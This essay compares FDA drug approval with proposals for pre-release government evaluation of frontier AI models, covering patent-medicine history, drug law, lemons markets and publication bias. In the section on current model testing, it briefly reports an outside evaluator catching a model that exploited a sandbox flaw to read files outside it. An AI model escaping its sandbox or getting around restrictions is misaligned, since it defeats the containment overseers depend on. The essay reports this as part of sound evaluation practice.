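# Strict regulators and credible experts: what drug approval can and cannot teach the evaluation of AI systems

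## What is being compared when people call for an "FDA for AI"?

An "FDA for AI" would be a government body that examines the most capable AI models before their developers can release them, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines new medicines. On 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order under which developers would release new models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* and Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) both reported the remark. Hassett was worried about hacking, as the AI company Anthropic had just disclosed that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit old flaws in widely used software. CSIS's *New Light-Touch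 Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the idea met resistance from the industry and inside the White House. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June provided only for voluntary access to models before release, as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains.

Others invoked the FDA before Hassett did. The emeritus professor Gary Marcus asked Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" in 2023, and several companies and advocacy groups have since proposed licences for training models, for releasing them, or for running the largest data centres. In *An FDA for AI?*, a Harvard paper, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) complain that the debate has mostly relied on "vague metaphors". The first step towards a more precise comparison is to look at what the FDA does.

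### How a drug reaches the market

In FDA's *The Drug Development Process*, a developer first tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals to answer basic questions about safety. Before giving the drug to a person, the company must file an investigational new drug application with the animal results, manufacturing details, trial plans and information about the people who will run the trials. A team that includes a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist has 30 days to review it. The team can impose a "clinical hold", for example because the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. According to FDA's *Step 3*, holds are rare, and the agency more often sends comments meant to improve the trial. Either way, the agency's experts see the study plan before the trial produces any results.

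Trials on people then run in three phases. The agency gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and work out how to design phase 3 | About 33% |
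| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug benefits a specific population, and catch rarer side effects | 25–30% |

Multiplying those rates means that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. More than three-quarters drop out before phase 3.

An approval decision rests mainly on pivotal trials, which are controlled clinical trials usually run in Phase 3. They compare patients on the drug with similar patients who are not on it. Without that comparison, nobody can separate the drug's effect from natural recovery, the placebo effect or wishful observation. US law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) quotes the statutory definition: adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly"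 conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. The company therefore has to prove a particular claim about a particular use, not that the drug is good in general.

The company then submits a dossier, called a new drug application, which must include everything from the animal work to the phase 3 data, including studies from abroad. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept it for review. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, reviewing a complete application takes 6 to 10 months, and each specialist examines one part of it while a supervisor checks the work. Meanwhile, inspectors travel to the trial sites and look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data by comparing the forms sent to the company with the original medical records and laboratory results. Around 2007, the FDA wrote that it did 300 to 400 of these inspections a year and that about 3% fell in the category for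 numerous or serious faults such as falsification. The agency also inspects the factory, because the company has to show that the product it will sell is the one it tested. In hard cases, the FDA may ask a committee of outside experts for advice, which it generally follows but does not have to.

A senior official then either approves the drug or sends the company a letter explaining what is wrong. After a refusal, the company can run more studies, correct the problem, ask for a hearing or withdraw. The FDA holds that no drug is absolutely safe, and it calls a drug "safe" when its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. Hassett's phrase "proven safe" therefore describes the FDA's standard only loosely, because the agency accepts considerable harm from a drug that helps enough and also rejects harmless drugs that don't work.

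After approving a drug, the FDA tracks reports of harm and can require further trials, change the label, or take the drug off the market. Some drugs for serious illnesses reach patients early through accelerated approval, which relies on a surrogate endpoint (a measurement such as the level of virus in the blood) instead of the outcome patients care about. The company must confirm the benefit afterwards.

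### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell call this kind of regime approval regulation, which they define as a regulator requiring a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then using the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Many rules have only one of these two parts. For instance, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but did not tie those reports to any decision about release.

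The power to demand tests and the power to refuse a product work much better together. A regulator with only the first can publish rules about how to test, but a firm that tests badly still gets to sell. Once the sale depends on the results, the regulator has a reason to check how the firm got them, and the firm has a reason to follow the rules. The regulator will usually also want more proof than the firm would have, which pushes the firm to test more. Because the newest drugs earn the most, a company with one approved product still wants to be on good terms with the people who will judge its next one.

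Conversely, when an official can refuse approval but no tests are required, the official has to decide using only the evidence the applicant chose to submit.

Carpenter and Ezell cite a follow-up of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. The FDA could still have pulled those drugs, but taking a medicine away from patients is presumably a harder threat to carry out than keeping it off the market. The count doesn't show why the studies were missing, and some may simply have been slow, but it fits the view that firms test most diligently while the FDA can still refuse approval.

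Most of the cost of approval regulation therefore comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether that cost is worth paying for drugs. They also doubt that the model would fit AI if copied unchanged, because it relies on conditions that AI may not meet, such as a clearly defined product and measurable risks.

### How developers test a frontier model now

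A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer tests it before release and usually publishes the results in a system card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defines a system card as a technical report on how an AI system was developed, evaluated and deployed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) is a good example. It has more than 200 pages and covers one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The tests fall into seven areas. Some measure dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. Others examine the model's behavior, such as whether it misleads users or gets around restrictions. A long final section measures ordinary usefulness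 in coding, science and office work.

Anthropic ran most of these evaluations itself but also brought in outside evaluators. One was METR, a research organisation whose findings matched Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of dangerously speeding up AI research. Another caught the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity and published it. Anthropic says outside evaluators' findings contribute to its decision to launch.

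The company still decides whether to release a model. Anthropic judged that this model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. It held that view "with some uncertainty" and released the general version with safeguards. Five months earlier, it had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because that model's abilities had grown so much. Both decisions may have been sound, but the seller made them, whereas an FDA official makes the same sort of decision about a drug, weighing its benefits against its known risks.

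Governments test models too. In the United States, this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Federal News Network reported that by May 2026 CAISI had carried out 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It had about 30 staff. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested the hacking skills of another model, Claude Opus 5, on a cyber range (a simulated network built for practice attacks). Anthropic included that work in the model's system card in July. Both centres depend on companies' cooperation, and neither can block a model's release.

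### Strictness, evidence, credibility and trust

People who want a government to add a veto tend to expect several benefits from it, but it could bring some of them without the others.

Strictness is how much proof a regulator demands before release and how readily it refuses. Quality of evidence is how likely the tests behind a claim were to reveal an error if the claim was false. A trial with no comparison group provides weak evidence because it counts patients who would have recovered anyway as successes. Credibility is how much people are justified in relying on an institution's verdict, while public trust is how much they actually rely on it. For example, many people may distrust a careful agency or trust someone who sells fake cures.

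A recent change at the FDA shows how all four differ. The agency had usually required two pivotal trials. In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced that the default would now be one, together with confirmatory evidence such as laboratory work on how the drug acts. Marty Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. By their figures, a drug that does nothing will pass a single trial by luck 250 times in 10,000. The chance of passing two is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. Taken alone, dropping the second trial makes a lucky pass some 40 times as likely. The confirmatory evidence should offset part of that increase, but the rule is still less strict than before.

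It is harder to say whether the evidence became worse. Prasad and Makary point out that two trials can mislead as badly as one if both compare the drug with an outdated treatment, or if the statistical plan was written after the results. They are right, and one good trial can be a better test than two poor ones. They also suggest that reviewers with one trial to read will hold it to a higher standard, but this is a prediction.

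The way the FDA developed and announced its one-trial policy also strained its credibility. Former senior FDA officials objected to the process, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. Makary later resigned, and the FDA has had only acting commissioners since, according to Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*. One of them, Kyle Diamantas, promised in a private letter in July to return to conventional ways of issuing guidance (BioCentury, *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements*, 2026). Yet the one-trial default had already reappeared in formal draft guidance in June (Latham & Watkins, *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). The dispute over procedure gave people a reason to rely on the agency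 less, but it did not change the data from any trial. Nor would it affect public trust among patients who never heard about it, who would go on taking approved medicines as before.

The same can happen with AI. A law that made developers pass fifty tests would be strict, but if the test questions had leaked into a model's training data, a perfect score would prove very little.

### Three claims about the drug record

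How much the history of medicine can support an FDA for AI depends largely on three claims.

One argument is that expert reviewers who can see a seller's raw data, and not just its brochure, correct its promotional claims. For AI, the equivalent would be evaluators who can work inside a developer and examine more than its system card.

Another comparison is to snake oil, a byword for worthless remedies sold as cures. The claim is that regulators ended this trade and that buyers and competing sellers had failed to end it on their own.

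The remaining claim is that when a regulator eases oversight, the quality of the evidence behind a technology falls, because companies that no longer have to run a demanding test will run a weaker one or none. Anyone testing this claim has to measure the strictness of oversight and the quality of evidence separately.

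## How did regulators come to police snake-oil claims?

For most of the nineteenth century, anyone in the United States could bottle a liquid, call it a cure for cancer and sell it. Federal control of the drug supply began in 1848, according to the FDA, and covered only imports. Congress did not regulate American-made medicines until 1906, and did not require sellers to prove that new medicines worked until 1962. Each law in between closed a gap in an earlier one, mostly by changing who had to prove what.

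### A trade built on newspaper advertising

"Patent medicines" were branded remedies, and almost none had a patent, as AIHP's *Patent Medicines and Drug Laws of the 20th Century* points out. One such remedy, Hamlin's Wizard Oil, came from a former magician in Chicago. It was at least half alcohol, and its makers marketed it for toothache, pneumonia and cancer.

Pilgrim Hall Museum's *Patent Medicine* traces the boom in these remedies to newspapers. Americans read more newspapers to follow the Civil War, and cheap wood-pulp paper then made room for far more advertising. Advertisers often targeted dyspepsia, a complaint so vague that Dr. E. Rowell's Invigorating Tonic could promise to treat headache, jaundice, piles and loss of memory. Vague complaints suited sellers because they often clear up without treatment, and the customer then credits the medicine.

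The best-known seller was Clark Stanley, the self-styled "Rattle Snake King". Hastings recounts in *The Original Snake Oil Salesman* that Stanley claimed to have learned the recipe from a Hopi medicine man, though there is no direct evidence for this. Stanley also claimed to have been born in Abilene, Texas, in 1854, 27 years before the town was founded. He sold his Snake Oil Liniment as a treatment for rheumatism, gout, frostbite, partial paralysis and snake bites, among other things. He had a factory in Rhode Island, said that only druggists sold the real product, and warned customers against imitations.

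Doctors called snake oil a fraud well before any regulator did. In 1882 the *Chicago Medical Review* described a "traveling quack" who had made good money selling rattlesnake oil to crowds in a city square. Such criticism did little to stop Stanley, who sold his liniment for decades.

### The 1906 Act and the cancer cure it let through

Experts had asked for a national law long before they got one. Peter Collier, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, recommended one in 1880, but Congress defeated the bill. Pharmacists tested ordinary medicines and found that these were substandard too. Apothecary's Cabinet (2005) reports that three-quarters of their belladonna leaf samples fell below the official standard, and that samples of lithia citrate had 15% of the strength on the label.

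Journalists took the subject to a much larger audience. In October 1905 the reporter Samuel Hopkins Adams began "The Great American Fraud", a series in *Collier's* magazine. Adams estimated that Americans would spend $75 million on patent medicines that year, and told readers how much alcohol and opium they were swallowing. He also explained that newspapers had kept quiet because some medicine makers' advertising contracts lapsed if the state passed a law against their products. A few months later Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public with its account of the meatpacking industry, and in June 1906 Congress passed the Food and Drugs Act.

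The Act made it a crime to ship "misbranded" medicine between states. A label could not be "false or misleading in any particular", and it had to state the amount of alcohol, morphine, cocaine and several other drugs. But sellers did not have to test their medicines or show evidence to anyone. The government had to find the product on the market and prove in court that the label was false.

The US Supreme Court soon ruled, in *United States v. Johnson* (1911), that even a false label could be legal. The defendant had shipped "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer". Prosecutors alleged that he knew the tablets and tonics were worthless. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the labels were false or at least misleading, but he ruled for the seller. He held that Congress had banned false statements about what a medicine was, such as its ingredients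 or place of manufacture, but not false praise of what it could do.

Holmes's argument was partly about grammar, but he also considered who would judge whether a drug was misbranded. The Act gave that job to the Bureau of Chemistry. Chemists can find out what is in a bottle, but Holmes thought them an odd choice to rule on medical effects, about which even doctors disagreed.

Three justices dissented. Justice Charles Evans Hughes agreed that a seller should go free when experts really differed, but wrote that some statements about cures were "downright falsehoods". The government had already used the Act against such claims in nearly thirty cases where sellers pleaded guilty or put up no defence. One seller had sold a "Pneumonia Cure" as food for the lungs, and another had sold a "Sure Thing Tonic". Hughes also showed that Congress had considered narrower wording and rejected it.

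Johnson's labels carried the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act". The government had guaranteed nothing, but a buyer could easily have thought it had. A weak law had given a fraudulent seller something to advertise. Any scheme that lets AI companies announce that they have complied with a testing rule carries the same risk.

### Proving that the seller lied

Congress responded with the Sherley Amendment of August 1912, which brought claims about cures under the Act if they were "false and fraudulent". Sellers challenged the amendment, but the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Seven Cases v. United States* (1916), with Hughes now writing for the majority. However, the word "fraudulent" meant that the government had to prove an intent to deceive. A seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy had committed no offence, and in practice a seller who convincingly pretended to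 believe in one avoided liability too.

The US District Court's *United States v. Natura* (1917) shows the difficulty prosecutors faced. The defendant's circular recommended one product for diabetes, kidney disease, bladder inflammation and toothache. The judge, sitting without a jury, found the defendant not guilty. It is hard to count the sellers who escaped punishment because of the intent rule, since prosecutors presumably declined to bring many cases they expected to lose.

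In 1916 the government charged Stanley with violating the Act. Its chemists had found that his liniment was light mineral oil with about 1% fat, probably from beef, some red pepper, and perhaps traces of camphor and turpentine. He was fined $20, about $500 in today's money. The case depended less on medical judgment than its fame suggests, because calling a liniment snake oil when it contains no snake is a false statement about its contents, which was an offence even under Holmes's narrow reading. A liniment of pure rattlesnake fat would have been harder to prosecute, though it would have been just as useless for paralysis.

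Other penalties varied widely. *Misbranding of "Mother Noble's Healing Syrup"* (1917), a court notice kept by the National Library of Medicine, records a fine of $40. In *Misbranding of Trask's Treatment for Constipation, Van Ogden Gargle* (1938), the maker of three remedies paid $25. *Misbranding of Sayman's Healing Salve, Dr. Sayman's Liniment* records a fine of $1,000 plus costs. These few cases don't establish an average, but $25 or $40 was little punishment for a company with national sales. The trade continued, and Hastings notes that shops were still selling Dr. Morse's Indian Root Pills in the 1960s.

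### Proof before sale

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison related to antifreeze. The company checked the flavour and appearance of its Elixir Sulfanilamide but did no safety tests, which the law did not require. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

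The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 began requiring companies to file an application showing that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Act also let the government prosecute false labeling without proving an intent to defraud. Still, the application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected, and the FDA could not object just because a drug didn't work.

In the US Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), Justice William O. Douglas described how the FDA had handled Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour and threatened miscarriage. The agency told the maker that its studies were too poorly controlled to justify its claims and urged it not to promote the drug for miscarriage. But the FDA still cleared Lutrexin, because safety was the only legal test. For the 24 years that this test applied, FDA reviewers could not keep a safe drug off the market even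 if they knew that a claim for it lacked support.

That changed after thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea. From the late 1950s it caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA never approved it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, repeatedly asked for better safety data and found the answers inadequate. The existing safety rule had therefore been enough to block approval, though the company had meanwhile given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors. Yet the law that followed is best known for its rule about whether drugs work. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings for several years on drug prices, misleading advertising and poor evidence, and public alarm over thalidomide got a struggling bill through Congress in October 1962.

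The FDA now had to approve or refuse each application, whereas before, a drug could be sold if the agency did not object. It also had to refuse any drug without "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, the standard that still governs approvals. Congress chose that phrase over "preponderance of the evidence", the usual test in civil courts. The chosen standard is weaker in one way, because a drug can pass even if many experts remain unconvinced. But the FDA's regulations required an "adequate and well-controlled" study to have a written plan, a sound way of choosing patients, steps to reduce bias and a comparison group. Reviewers would disregard isolated case reports and "random experience", so customer testimonials did not count as evidence.

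### Checking the drugs already on sale

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared only for safety. The agency had let 9,457 applications take effect since 1938, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market. It couldn't judge them all itself, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences.

In the National Academy of Sciences' *The Drug Efficacy Study*, 180 specialists sat on 30 panels, each covering a type of drug. They read what manufacturers submitted, asked them for more, searched the FDA's files and added what they knew from the medical literature. They judged every claim separately, so a drug sold for five conditions needed five judgments.

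*A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reprints the totals the FDA later gave Congress. The review covered about 3,400 products with more than 16,000 claimed uses. By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of the products effective for at least one use. The remaining 1,175 or so, about 35%, had no proven use, although a few were still in dispute.

This review is the nearest thing to a measurement of how good drug claims were before the law required proof. It was lenient, because a product with one sound use and four baseless ones counted as a success. However, a drug that failed might have worked but never had a decent trial. The review also missed the thousands of drugs that had already left the market, which may have been better or worse than the survivors. Most of the drugs it covered came from companies that had filed an application with the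 FDA and dealt with doctors, not from sellers of medicine-show tonics. Even so, about two-thirds of them had at least one use that held up, so much of the market before 1962 was not snake oil.

Edward Freis chaired one of two panels that reviewed about 300 heart and blood-pressure products, and he described their findings in *Cardiovascular Drugs* (Freis, 1970). For several types of drug, the panels could not find a single well-designed controlled trial, and the evidence was often "a few testimonials". The evidence was worst for drugs judged mainly by how the patient felt. Freis cites a trial of long-acting pills for angina (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart) in which half the patients on placebo reported fewer attacks for the first two to four months. None of the pills did better than the placebo. A doctor prescribing them would have seen many patients improve and could honestly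 have concluded that the pills worked.

The panels also found mixtures of blood-pressure drugs with vitamins, which Freis blamed on "wishful thinking, blind faith, and ignorance". But the evidence was good or excellent for digitalis, many blood-pressure drugs and diuretics, so proper trials had been possible all along for at least some conditions. Where there were no good trials, the panels had to rely on published reports and their own clinical experience, which meant that some of their verdicts rested on expert opinion too.

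Getting failed drugs off the market took far longer than judging them. Lutrexin's maker had given the panel a list of references, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. When the FDA moved to withdraw approval, the company sued. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld the FDA's standards for evidence but ruled that the company was entitled to a hearing. Freis had found even less support for drugs meant to widen blood vessels in the limbs than for the angina pills. According to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency reached its final decision on one of these drugs, isoxsuprine, in July 2020. A few cases are still open, including one on long-acting nitroglycerin, and the drugs involved may stay on sale until their cases close.

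The FDA had a harder time with old drugs than with new ones, because old drugs stayed on the market during delays while new ones had to wait. Anyone who adds a proof requirement for AI after the products are in wide use can expect the same problem, though AI models go out of date much faster than medicines.

### Who deserves the credit?

Private experts were arguably the first to police snake-oil claims. The American Medical Association (AMA) set up its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905, a year before the first federal law. The AMA's *The Propaganda for Reform in Proprietary Medicines* collects the council's findings. Through its laboratory and journal, the AMA began with products advertised to doctors, because it thought the profession should clean up "within its own ranks", and then turned to patent medicines. Most of the early exposure of bad remedies came from outside government,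 from the AMA, Adams and the pharmacists. Even the Drug Efficacy Study relied on outside specialists.

The private effort produced much of the knowledge that regulators later used, but it could not keep a product off the market. The council could publish a damning analysis, but mostly doctors would read it, and the remedy would stay on sale. The council's work did not settle what doctors prescribed, either. Sixty years after it began, Freis's panels were still finding heart drugs that rested on testimonials.

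A more cynical account is that established drug companies helped bring about strict regulation because they benefit from it. A large company can afford trials that a small rival can't, and it gains when the law drives out cheap imitators. This would help explain why some older drugs were exempted from the 1962 effectiveness rule. It also fits the fact that the 1962 law made new drugs more expensive to develop, which is hardest on companies with nothing yet to sell. Economists still argue over how much the law raised that cost.

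But medicine makers often fought the rules. According to the government's brief in *Johnson*, the 1906 bill drew opposition because it would cover false claims about cures. Mintz (1969) reported in *Science* that Upjohn, a leading member of the industry's trade association, went to federal court to keep selling Panalba, a popular antibiotic combination, after the Academy's experts judged it hazardous. These fights make it unlikely that the large companies dictated the laws, though they don't rule out the cynical account, since a company can resist a rule and still profit once its rivals have to obey it.

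Scandals explain when Congress passed drug laws better than they explain what the laws required. Congress ignored its own chemist's advice in 1880 and acted in 1906, after Adams and Sinclair published their exposés. It acted again within a year of the Elixir deaths, and within months of the thalidomide news. But Senator Royal Copeland was already arguing for the 1938 Act in 1935, two years before the Elixir deaths. The 1962 law required proof that drugs worked, although the thalidomide disaster had nothing to do with that question. The Sherley Amendment followed a court ruling rather than a disaster. The laws' requirements seem to have come from proposals that officials, experts and legislators had prepared earlier.

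### Laetrile and the patients who wanted it

Demand for unapproved remedies survived the 1962 law. In the 1970s many cancer patients wanted Laetrile, a name for several preparations related to amygdalin, a substance found in the kernels of most fruits. The FDA had not approved it. In 1975 patients and their spouses sued to stop the government from interfering with shipments, and a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled for them, finding the drug nontoxic and effective.

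The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Rutherford* (1979) recounts that an appeals court then sent the question back to the FDA, whose commissioner found no adequate, well-controlled study showing that Laetrile was either safe or effective. The appeals court still allowed injections for terminally ill patients, reasoning that "safe" and "effective" had no sensible meaning for people who would die whatever anyone did.

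The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that a drug can be effective without curing anyone if, say, it relieves pain or prolongs life as its seller claims. Doctors often can't tell which patients are terminal until afterwards, so some who chose Laetrile might give up a treatment that would have saved them. The justices also cited earlier cancer "cures", including coloured floodlamps and a paste of glycerin and Limburger cheese.

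The ruling settled what federal law required, but people still wanted the drug. More than twenty states legalised Laetrile within their borders. Promoters also called it "vitamin B17", anticipating the market in dietary supplements that grew after Congress loosened the rules in 1994. Charles Moertel and colleagues gave it to 178 cancer patients in a trial published in 1982 and found no substantive benefit. Several patients showed signs of cyanide poisoning. Clinics in Mexico kept offering it to Americans who crossed the border.

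## Why might an expert reviewer's verdict be worth more than a seller's claim?

Patients who crossed into Mexico for Laetrile had no good way to tell whether it was working. A tumour can shrink, grow or stay the same for reasons unrelated to a drug, and nobody can see how a patient would have fared without it. Katz (2007) argues in *Pharmaceutical Lemons* that this ignorance hurts honest drug companies as well as patients, because a company with a good medicine cannot prove it to people who have heard the same promises from every other seller. An expert reviewer could help both patients and honest companies, but only under certain conditions.

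### How bad medicines drive out good ones

Katz starts from a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof about used cars, some of which are bad ("lemons"). A car's owner knows whether it is a lemon, but a buyer doesn't. Suppose three cars are worth $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000 to a buyer, and each owner would accept 10% less than that. If buyers could tell the cars apart, all three would sell. Since they can't, they will offer at most the average value, $4,000. The owner of the best car wants $5,400, so he withdraws it. The other two are worth $3,000 on average, so the owner of the middle car, who wants $3,600, withdraws it too, leaving only the lemon for sale.

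Someone who buys a defective used car at least finds out soon. Economists distinguish search goods, such as a dress, which buyers can judge in the shop, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge after trying them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Car repairs are a standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that customers still worry after paying, because the mechanic may have charged for work the car didn't need.

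Some medicines are close to experience goods. Someone who often takes the same headache pill learns roughly how well it works. But a patient who takes a drug to prevent a heart attack and doesn't have one can't tell whether the drug prevented it. Drugs also affect people differently, so Katz argues that only large samples and careful statistics can reveal their quality, and most practising doctors have neither. The angina patients who improved on a placebo show how badly personal experience can mislead.

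Akerlof's model predicts that trade will shrink or stop, yet nineteenth-century Americans bought patent medicines in large quantities. Katz argues that quack remedies cost so little to make that sellers could survive on customers who were ignorant or willing to take a cheap gamble. A market for good medicines, which need expensive research, failed to develop.

That fits the history, but so does the simpler explanation that nobody yet knew how to make many good medicines. The economist Sam Peltzman, who studied the 1962 law, considered a version of Katz's theory in a footnote and rejected it. Peltzman reasoned that if the FDA's approval added more to a drug's value than it cost to obtain, companies should have launched more new drugs after 1962, but they launched fewer. Katz answers that approvals later recovered, to an average of 18.5 a year in the 1980s and 27.4 in the 1990s, but accepts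 that advances in biology could account for that rise. The lemons argument gives good reason to think honest sellers need someone to vouch for them, but it doesn't show whether the FDA has led to more good drugs overall.

### Can sellers vouch for themselves?

A seller might back a claim with a guarantee. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company of London promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product, a ball that gave off carbolic acid fumes. Mrs Carlill used it as directed, caught influenza and won the money in court. The company had made the promise because it thought no court would enforce it. It later made a brief, much more restricted offer, then stopped promising rewards. Carlill could prove that she had influenza, but a patient who has a stroke while taking a drug meant to prevent strokes can't prove that the drug failed, since even a good drug only lowers the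 risk.

Expensive advertising can also signal quality, because a company would be foolish to spend so much promoting a product it expects customers to abandon soon. But this works only if customers discover that a product is bad before the company has earned its money back, and Clark Stanley, the snake oil seller, had decades to do that. Competitors could expose a bad drug, but they often lack the data, and a competitor whose own drug is equally useless has a strong reason to keep quiet. Lawsuits come after the harm and require evidence of it, which gives companies a reason not to look for that evidence.

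Doctors are a better safeguard, since they know more than their patients and many have no stake in a particular drug. But Katz notes that a doctor knows only slightly more than the patient about a new drug until someone has tested it on enough people. A private body could test drugs and award a seal, but buyers would then have to judge the seal, which is also a credence good.

### Access, skill and independence

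A reviewer's verdict can be worth more than a seller's claim because the reviewer can give good drugs a verdict that bad ones can't get. For the verdict to mean much, the reviewer needs access to all the data, the skill to judge it, and independence from the seller. People often call this combination "insider expertise", but a reviewer can have any one of the three without the others.

The Cochrane group, a respected non-profit network that pools the results of medical trials, had skill and independence when it reviewed the influenza drug Tamiflu, but it lacked access. Kapczynski (2018) describes the case in *Dangerous Times*. Cochrane's early review was largely favourable. An outside researcher then pointed out problems with some unpublished trials behind it, and the manufacturer, Roche, refused to hand over the data. The reviewers got it only after four years and a public campaign by a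 medical journal. Once they could see more of the evidence, the same reviewers reversed their earlier findings and no longer recommended the drug for reducing symptoms. Outside evaluators of AI models can be in the same position if the developer decides what they see.

The 2015 court case *Amarin v. FDA* shows why a reviewer's skill matters. Amarin wanted to promote its fish-oil drug for a use that the FDA had not approved. FDA reviewers had studied trials of similar drugs and thought the evidence of benefit was inadequate. A federal judge, without a full record or expert testimony, ruled that the company could promote the drug for reducing the risk of coronary artery disease. Kapczynski objects that judges have neither the training nor the data to make such decisions. A large trial by the company later found fewer heart attacks and strokes among high-risk patients taking the drug, and the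 FDA approved it for that kind of use in 2019. The judge may have been right about the drug, but he had no reliable way of knowing that in 2015.

A drug company's own scientists have full access and the necessary skill, but they work for the seller. Outside bodies can also lose their independence. In 1929 the American Medical Association, whose council had exposed many bad remedies, introduced a Seal of Acceptance for medicines. It dropped the programme in the mid-1950s, although its experts were no less competent than before. Katz cites the economic historian Peter Temin, who concluded that the association did this mainly because it needed the money that unrestricted drug advertising brought in.

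The FDA has charged companies for reviewing their drugs since 1992, and these fees now pay for most of its work on human drugs. Critics say this gives it the same weakness. But a company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and unlike an advertiser unhappy with the medical association, it can't go elsewhere and still sell the drug in the United States. The fees do give companies influence over how the FDA works, because the agency negotiates the fee programme with them every five years and agrees to review deadlines. This pressure is therefore more likely to affect the speed of reviews than to secure a particular verdict, though a hurried reviewer can miss things.

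Staff also move to the companies they used to regulate. Scott Gottlieb, for example, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer in 2019, within three months of stepping down as FDA commissioner. A reviewer who hopes for such a job might go easy on a future employer. But companies also hire former reviewers because they know what the FDA will reject, and a reviewer can build a reputation for knowing this by being demanding. These moves are a reason to watch for capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, but they don't prove it. Large companies also do better at the FDA than small ones, but that doesn't prove capture either. Katz cites work by Daniel Carpenter arguing that capture need not fully explain this advantage. Reviewers may have more to go on when a company's earlier drugs turned out well.

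### What the journals left out

The best measurement of how much a reviewer's access matters comes from antidepressant trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 drugs with the journal articles about the same trials. Erick Turner, a former FDA medical reviewer, knew what the agency's files contained. Because companies must give the agency each trial's plan in advance and the raw data later, they can't easily hide a failed trial from it or change a trial's goal afterwards.

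The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive and most of the others negative. The researchers labelled the unclear ones "questionable". They then searched the medical literature for all 74 trials and wrote to the companies about any they couldn't find.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
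|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all 51 published articles would have found that 48 (94%) were positive. In 11 of those, the drug had failed on the outcome the company originally chose, but the article highlighted a more favourable result. Nine of the 11 omitted the original result.

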